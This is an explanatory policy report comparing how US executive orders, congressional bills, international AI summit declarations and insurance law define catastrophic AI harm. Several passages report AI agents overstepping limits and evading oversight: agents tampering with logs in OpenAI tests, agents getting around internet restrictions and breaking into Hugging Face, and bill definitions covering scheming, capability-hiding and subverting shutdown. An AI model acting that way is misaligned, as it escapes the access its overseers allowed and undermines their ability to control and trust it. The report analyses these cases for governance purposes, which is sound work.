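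## Definitions in US federal orders, policy papers and bills

Congress defined "global catastrophic risk" in a 2022 act on emergency planning, but it has never enacted a definition of catastrophe that applies to AI developers. The nearest federal definitions are in presidential orders, which a later president can cancel, and in bills, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

### Dual-use foundation models

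President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a "serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

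These examples resemble the three pathways in the state laws, but the order's list was open-ended and had no severity threshold. The control example was narrower than California's in that it required deception or obfuscation. An agent that openly broke out of its sandbox and left a full record of its escape would evade control under the state laws, but it would not fit the order's example. The agents that tried to tamper with logs during OpenAI's tests fit that example much better.

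Under the order, a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. The state laws leave unclear whether to judge a model with its safeguards in place.

Companies had to tell the government how they trained and protected these models and share the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that state lawmakers later used. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, so the order could cover a specialized gene-design system, which the state laws leave out. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

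### National security instead of catastrophe

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks, the development of CBRN weapons and explosives, and new security vulnerabilities. It does not list loss of control among these risks. It does recommend research on how to understand and control AI systems, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

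Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government before release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the purpose as "national security and cybersecurity assessment". According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government can get access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much harm officials would have to foresee before they asked a company to delay a model.

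On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards will probably have to identify the dangers the controls are meant to address, so they could become the administration's closest equivalent to a definition of catastrophe.

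The new name is confusing, because "superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than people. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence. If the word is used as the administration uses it, the ban would also cover spam filters.

Executive documents have tended to describe the danger as a risk to national security. Even Biden's order referred to serious risks to security rather than catastrophes, although it also included threats to public health and the evasion of human control.

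A national security risk can be much smaller than a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service used a model to find a flaw in a US military satellite network and then read the network's messages for a year, any government would call that a national security risk. The operation would still fall outside the state definitions, because it would injure nobody and destroy no property.

The term can also leave out large harms. The state definition covers an escaped model that kills 60 patients by slowing down a hospital's computers, but a review that looks for weapons and foreign enemies could easily miss that danger. Officials may treat any event that kills 60 Americans as a national security matter, though the term does not require it.

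The government has good reason to concentrate on national security, because it has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign spies that companies lack. But "national security" has no threshold that outsiders can check, and American courts often defer to the president on it. If the test is 50 casualties, a company or a judge can at least dispute the estimate.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, takes a very broad view of loss of control. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of these things:

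- acts against its instructions or programming
- breaks rules that its designers or operators have set
- alters "operational rules or safety constraints without authorization"
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals that people did not intend
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the last item mentions harm. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 120 words after a user asks for 100 has created a loss-of-control scenario. A court could use the word "otherwise" to argue that the earlier items must also involve harm to humanity. That would exclude the chatbot, but also a model that disabled its off switch and had not yet hurt anyone, which the senators surely wanted to cover.

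The bill lists loss-of-control scenarios as one kind of "adverse AI incident". Others include threats to critical infrastructure, a risk that an adversary will weaponize the system, and "scheming behavior", such as a system hiding its true capabilities from its operators. An attempt at any of these also counts. The bill's list includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as well. This could cover mass unemployment, which the state laws don't cover, although the word "and" suggests that civil liberties and competition would have to be eroded too.

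The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely adverse incidents are for each advanced system. It does not require developers to report every incident, which would produce too many reports to handle under such broad definitions. The department would still need to grade incidents by severity, because the chance that a chatbot will break at least one instruction is close to 100 percent. That may be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists metrics for loss of control among the tools that do not yet exist.

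The bill would bar anyone from deploying an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in the program. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, which is much tougher than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was no timetable for votes on Hawley's bill or two competing Senate proposals.

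### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican of California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat of Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as Roll Call (2026) reported. The draft keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but changes much of the wording around them. The sponsors then turned its safety provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and undid some of those changes.

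| Question | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is the causal link? | The developer's activities "materially contribute" | The harm is "a result of" what the model does | Same as the states |
| What help with weapons counts? | "Expert-level" help with CBRN weapons | Help with CBRN weapons that is "not publicly available" | Same as the draft, plus cyber weapons |
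| What is excluded? | Public information, harm from other software, lawful federal activity | Lawful federal activity | Same as the states |
| Can a fall in share prices count as property damage? | No | Not ruled out | No |
| Is theft of model weights reportable? | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes |
| Is loss of control reportable? | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes |
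| Is deception of the developer reportable? | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | Same as the states |

The June draft has no single-incident rule, so it covers a long series of attacks more easily than the state laws do. If an unsupervised model killed 400 patients in attacks on ten hospitals, all the deaths would count, even if the attacks were separate incidents.

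The June draft may be narrower on causation, however. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "results from" in a federal drug law ordinarily requires a but-for cause. If judges read the draft the same way, and two companies' models each gave terrorists enough help to make a nerve agent, neither model would count as a cause of the deaths, because the other would have been enough. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by returning to "materially contribute".

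The phrase "not publicly available" avoids the question of what counts as expert-level help, so simple lessons in making a crude chemical weapon could qualify. But because anyone can use a publicly released chatbot, a developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available, or that a rival's free model already offers the same help. The state laws block this argument because they do not count foundation models as public sources. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule in its exclusion for public information, so a court would probably apply it to the weapons pathway too. The June draft has no such rule.

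Adding cyber weapons fills a large gap in the state laws, which mostly leave out cyberattacks that people direct. Under the FRONTIER Act, if criminals closely direct a model as it writes new malware that shuts down a power grid and kills 60 people, the deaths would count. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", so it is less clear whether the term includes a stolen password or a convincing fake email.

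#### Reportable incidents

Both federal texts would restore an early warning that the state laws lack by requiring developers to report a theft of model weights even if no one has used the stolen model yet. The June draft also makes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" reportable. This could include every time a user tricks a model into giving forbidden advice about chemical weapons, so large developers might have to file thousands of reports. The FRONTIER Act drops this item and adds harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

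The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly have been reportable under the June draft, since OpenAI's restrictions on internet access failed. Whether it would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act depends mainly on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox has evaded its developer's control. OpenAI could reply that it was always able to shut its agents down. The essay's reading is more convincing, because a reporting rule that applies even when no one is injured is presumably meant to catch escapes before they become disasters.

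#### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bills also define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase with no equivalent in the state laws. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organizations would use this standard to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

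Suppose a model will probably save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but has a 1 percent chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people. That is 200 expected deaths a year, so the benefits outweigh the risk by 25 to 1. If a cheap safeguard would halve the risk without reducing the benefits, the definition still wouldn't require it, because the model already passes. Tort law usually would require it, even when an activity is worthwhile overall.

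The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which could partly solve this problem. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which models and companies the bill covers. Only Congress could change the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

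### Imminent risk and the power to stop a model

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses it only internally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

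The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Every risk that exists is present, so this definition, taken literally, would let the secretary suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk. For example, a model that might help someone start a pandemic in five years poses that risk today, even though the pandemic isn't imminent. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, because otherwise the word "imminent" would have no effect.

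Trahan's summary also describes these orders as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might have other grounds. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again by July 1, according to Lawfare. If officials described a similar action as protecting national security rather than preventing a catastrophe, they could argue that the company was not entitled to the time limits and hearing.

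On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the bill defines catastrophe by the familiar thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's policy proposals in June had instead referred to "significant" harm. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). The article reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

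The difference matters most when a company is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. The secretary could issue an order first and defend it later under the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic's bill would require government lawyers to persuade a judge before the release. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but the evidence might be complicated biology tests that the judge had never seen.

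The government would also have trouble showing imminence. Suppose the model is about to be released and would help a small group make a pandemic virus. The group would need a year of laboratory work, so the deaths would not be imminent. Judges deciding whether to stop something in advance usually ask whether the *harm* is imminent, so the government could lose unless the bill made clear that an imminent release was enough. A better test would be whether the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass.

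The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, does not appear to require that harm be imminent. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order an AI system slowed or shut down if it "can cause catastrophic harm". This wording concerns a system's abilities, so a well-guarded model could qualify if its abilities were dangerous enough.

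### The Senate negotiations

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a separate bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar referred more broadly to "the risks posed by AI systems", Gold reported. The senators had not released the bill's text.

If the bill followed Cruz's description, it would be much narrower than any of the state laws. It would focus on biological and nuclear weapons and leave out cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical attacks, such as the release of a nerve agent in a railway station. That focus makes some sense because biological and nuclear weapons could kill far more people than most other weapons, but it would be a strange response to that summer's break-ins by AI agents.

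Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws.

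By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that a committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### What federal preemption would do to the state definitions

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but most of the newer proposals include a narrower form of preemption.

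The June draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the draft would leave in place general laws, common-law remedies and laws on how people use or deploy AI, and that preemption would end after three years. The FRONTIER Act would instead preempt state laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the act targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

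The state definitions would remain law but have little practical effect. Developers would no longer have to assess "catastrophic risk" as California defines it or report a "critical safety incident" to New York. States would also lose the ability to improve these definitions. Illinois, for example, could not require developers' risk reports to count a series of attacks together or use a lower casualty threshold of 20.

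California's whistleblower protections might remain in force under the FRONTIER Act, because protecting employees is not one of the subjects the Act lists. An engineer could then have state protection for reporting a danger that the company had no federal duty to assess. This could easily happen with a model below the computing threshold, because California's whistleblower rule covers those models too.

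Preemption would be easier to justify if the federal rules were clearly stronger. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger in some respects, since it has broader reporting duties and a power to stop models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping preemption makes it harmful overall as written. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

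The timing could also create a gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If preemption began on the day the bill became law, developers could spend months with no enforceable duty to tell any government about an escaped model. A similar gap could open when the June draft's preemption ends, although the old state laws would normally become enforceable again if their legislatures had not repealed them.

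These bills will expire unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

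## Catastrophic harm in international AI declarations

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Most of them also endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which does not contain the words "catastrophic", "safety", "risk" or "harm". Neither declaration is legally binding, and no summit declaration has set a threshold for catastrophic harm.

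| Text | Who signed | Words for the gravest harm | Does it cover loss of control? | Does it mention safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "issues of control" | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks" | Yes, as evading "human oversight" | Yes |
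| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | "Severe risks" that would be "intolerable" | Not by name | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | No | No |

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm must stem from "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models, a condition that resembles the EU AI Act's focus on high-impact capabilities. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human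 intent", which could cover anything from an agent that ignores one instruction to a system that nobody can ever switch off.

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI more broadly than the state laws do, because it includes specialized systems with dangerous abilities. Its definition could cover the drug-discovery system that designed potential chemical weapons, but the state laws probably don't cover it.

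The declaration otherwise offers few criteria to apply. It has no casualty figure, and "potential" is a much weaker standard of likelihood than "foreseeable and material". A government that feared human extinction and one that feared a single chemical attack could both sign without agreeing on anything more specific. The text also allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", so each country could still define catastrophe for itself.

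A declaration like this can still influence later documents by giving governments a shared vocabulary. Bletchley's "deliberate or unintentional" harm is close to the "malicious uses and malfunctions" in SB 53's findings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 meeting at which participants noted that similar categories appear in Chinese AI law. A summit can also commission research, as Bletchley did with the International AI Safety Report. Most importantly for definitions, it can leave others to define severe harm, as governments did in Seoul six months later.

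### Severe risks in Seoul

Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The declaration doesn't mention catastrophic or severe harm. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals".

At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which gives two examples of how a model could pose "severe risks". The first is an ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is an ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration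 but are not listed as signatories to this statement.

The first example would cover a terrorist group that used a model to make a nerve agent and attacked a railway station with it, but not a government's army that used the same model to make the same nerve agent, because the example is limited to non-state actors. The state laws have no such limit, though they exclude lawful activity of the US federal government. The second example is broader in one way than its counterpart in the state laws, because it covers what a model can do or tends to do, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The agents that got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face showed this tendency.

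The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, and a Computer Weekly headline described the countries as setting "red lines". The statement itself refers only to an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, so a government could sign it without committing to any particular threshold.

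### Who was to define "intolerable"

Sixteen companies made a firmer promise in Seoul by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces. The signatories included the leading American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China, whose government did not sign the ministerial statement.

Each company agreed to set its own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It was to seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it had chosen the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable risk. Companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit, which opened on February 10, 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's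 risks below the thresholds.

In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the 16 original signatories of the commitments, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies had signed the commitments by then, but METR's December 2025 edition still listed 12 frameworks.

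The frameworks that companies did publish differ widely. OpenAI's sets a threshold of thousands of victims, while Anthropic's gives no overall figure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined some of its thresholds. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that it kept a list of worrying CBRN capabilities, which it shared only with selected organizations. The commitments allow companies to keep sensitive details private, and publishing a list of the most useful steps toward a biological weapon would be a bad idea. But without the list, outsiders can't tell what the company considers intolerable.

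The promise not to deploy a model is also less strict than it looks, because the commitments let a company define its thresholds by either capability or risk. Suppose the threshold is a model's ability to teach a novice to make a nerve agent. Monitoring users and blocking suspicious requests would make an attack less likely, but the model would still have the ability, so under a literal reading of the promise the company could never release it. If the threshold is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, the same safeguards might bring the risk below it. Companies mostly write capability thresholds but still release models that cross them once they judge the safeguards strong enough, as OpenAI did with Astra.

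Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop automatic pauses from its policy is harder to reconcile with the pledge. The company could point out that the commitments expect signatories' approaches to "evolve", provided the signatories explain the changes publicly. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means a company can weaken its promise as long as it publishes its reasons.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below their own thresholds. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. The Seoul commitments state that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company has crossed a threshold, but they don't assign anyone outside the company to check.

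### Paris

Ministers were supposed to have proposals for shared thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025, but the statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) contains none. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks it names are those to "information integrity", roughly the risks from false or misleading content. It does not mention severe or catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control, and most of it concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development.

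The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that China and the summit's joint organizers, France and India, signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American objection seems to have been nearly the opposite, as Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain's refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in severe risks, since it wanted the text to be stronger on national security, one of the subjects most closely connected to them.

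The EU's member states approved the statement a few days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classifies it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

### New Delhi

There was no similar split over the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements at the time. A copy of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 countries and organizations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91.

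The section closest to safety, "Secure and Trusted AI", recognizes the importance of security, technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Security could include protecting a model's weights from theft, but the declaration doesn't explain what AI systems need to be secure against.

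Companies also made two new commitments in New Delhi. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes the first, under which companies will help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. This could be valuable, especially as mass unemployment is one of the harms the state definitions leave out. But unlike the Seoul commitments, it doesn't involve companies deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

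### United Nations and Council of Europe texts

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess the technology. The panel's first report (2026) warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, and that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The warning brought the subject of catastrophe back into an international document less than five months after the New Delhi summit.

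The report's executive summary doesn't specify how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic. Its examples of malicious use include biotechnology and cyberattacks, but also fraud, which is usually far from catastrophic. It also says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Governments at Bletchley also distinguished between harm from AI itself and harm from malicious users.

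The panel observes that developers still define their own risk thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification". It cannot require either, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The report doesn't represent the views of the UN or its member states.

The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, is a statement by governments. The passage that the panel quotes calls for reducing the risks of emerging technologies and keeping people in charge of them, while promoting development and human rights. The passage doesn't separate severe risks from ordinary ones.

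The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the summit texts, it is a treaty and binds the countries that ratify it. They must consider how severe and how probable an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law could be, and whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no category of catastrophic harm. It covers a pandemic started with a model's help, which would violate the right to life, but it also covers a biased system for awarding housing benefits, and the text doesn't distinguish between them. Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.

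### Retreat or relocation?

The summit texts alone suggest that governments retreated from the subject of catastrophic risk. The texts first used "catastrophic", then "severe", then neither word, and none included the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the rhetoric in Paris emphasized AI's benefits over its harms. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on what Brookings calls a "pro-growth approach to AI". When the UN consulted on its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that July, governments' top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while nearly every other group ranked safety first.

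The need to win support from 87 countries instead of 28 is a more innocent explanation for the milder wording, but it can't be the whole explanation. Many countries have little access to advanced AI and reasonably want to discuss access first. Yet the United States, China and India had all accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, and the larger group could have repeated the old sentence without agreeing to any new duty.

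On the other reading, the summits dropped the subject because laws and technical bodies already covered it. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records an agreement by ten countries and the EU to coordinate research on AI safety. Within five months of the Paris summit, the EU had a code of practice that named CBRN weapons and loss of control, and California had enacted SB 53 by the end of September 2025. SB 53 made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Participants at the Brookings meeting saw international bodies' views of AI risks converging, partly because of the two big scientific reports.

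This reading is right that the detailed work now happens in legislation, but the process was less orderly than it suggests. EU lawmakers had voted for the AI Act, including its definition of systemic risk, before the Seoul summit began, and California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, so legislators weren't taking over from an international effort that had ended. Such laws also apply in only a few places. Kenya and Indonesia signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, but they have no say over whether California's threshold should be 50 casualties or 500, even though a pandemic would reach them too.

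The legal duties also leave out the strongest Seoul commitment, which is to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot reduce to a tolerable level. SB 53 requires this only if the company's own framework does. The EU's rules come closer because they require mitigation, but companies that sign the code still propose their own definitions of acceptable risk.

Governments' joint action therefore looks more like a retreat, even though some governments have gone much further on their own. The UN could still return to shared thresholds. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, but that meeting will be the last under the dialogue's current mandate.

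## How insurance, disaster law and national risk registers define catastrophe

Governments have not agreed on a threshold for AI catastrophe, but insurers, nuclear regulators and emergency planners set thresholds for other disasters long ago. Most of these are either far lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the state AI laws, or not numerical. Most also apply to events that have already happened, whereas an AI developer has to judge a risk in advance.

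### Insurance triggers

In US insurance, Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, gives an event a catastrophe number when it expects insured losses to exceed $25 million and to affect "a significant number of policyholders and insurers", according to Verisk's *PCS Consolidated Methodology Paper*. Insurers originally used PCS data to decide how much money to set aside for claims. They now also use it to pass risk on to others and to check their computer models of disasters, according to Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*.

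Whether an event counts as a PCS catastrophe depends on how many policyholders and insurers it affects, as well as the size of the loss. If an AI model burned down a $1 billion factory insured by a single company, the fire would not qualify, because it would affect only one policyholder and one insurer. A hailstorm that did $3,000 of damage to each of 10,000 cars could qualify, with a total loss of $30 million.

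Terrorism insurance has separate triggers. Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's dollars, and many then stopped covering terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). In response, Congress passed TRIA in 2002, which requires insurers to offer commercial terrorism cover in return for the Treasury sharing very large losses.

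The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses. Total losses from terrorism that year must also exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums in the eligible types of insurance, and the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that.

Suppose an attack causes $1 billion of insured losses, all borne by one insurer with $2 billion in eligible premiums. The insurer's deductible is $400 million, so the Treasury pays 80 percent of the remaining $600 million, or $480 million. If ten insurers of that size split the losses equally, each loses $100 million, which is below its deductible, and the Treasury pays nothing. Whether the Treasury pays therefore depends on whether any single insurer's losses exceed its deductible.

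| Insurance trigger | Amount | How many times larger is $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIA certification | $5 million from one attack | 200 |
| PCS catastrophe | $25 million | 40 |
| TRIA payments | $200 million in a year | 5 |
| PCS cyber catastrophe | $250 million | 4 |

The figure for cyber catastrophes comes from Verisk's *PCS Global Specialty Lines*. The comparison slightly overstates the gap between the insurance triggers and the state laws' thresholds, because the triggers count only insured losses while the state laws count all property damage. But a disaster that destroyed $1 billion of property would pass the $25 million insurance trigger even if owners had insured only 3 percent of it.

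Neither system counts deaths. TRIA excludes life and health insurance, so 51 deaths would register mainly through other claims, such as workers' compensation for deaths on the job. Those claims would have to average about $98,000 per death to reach $5 million and about $3.9 million to reach $200 million.

A model that attacked a power grid by itself would probably not trigger TRIA, however much damage it did. The act covers only attacks that an "individual or individuals" commit to coerce the public or the government. The state AI laws, by contrast, mostly leave out cyberattacks that people closely direct.

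The Treasury has never certified an attack. *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* (Snape) reports that TRIA expires at the end of 2027, and that the House voted in June 2026 to extend it through 2034 and to raise the certification minimum to $10 million starting in 2029. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the Senate passed its own extension on September 28, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences over the thresholds.

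### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents, has a category called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To qualify, an event must release a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material beyond the site and cause, or be likely to cause, substantial damage there. For commercial power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether an event qualifies, and no court can review its decision.

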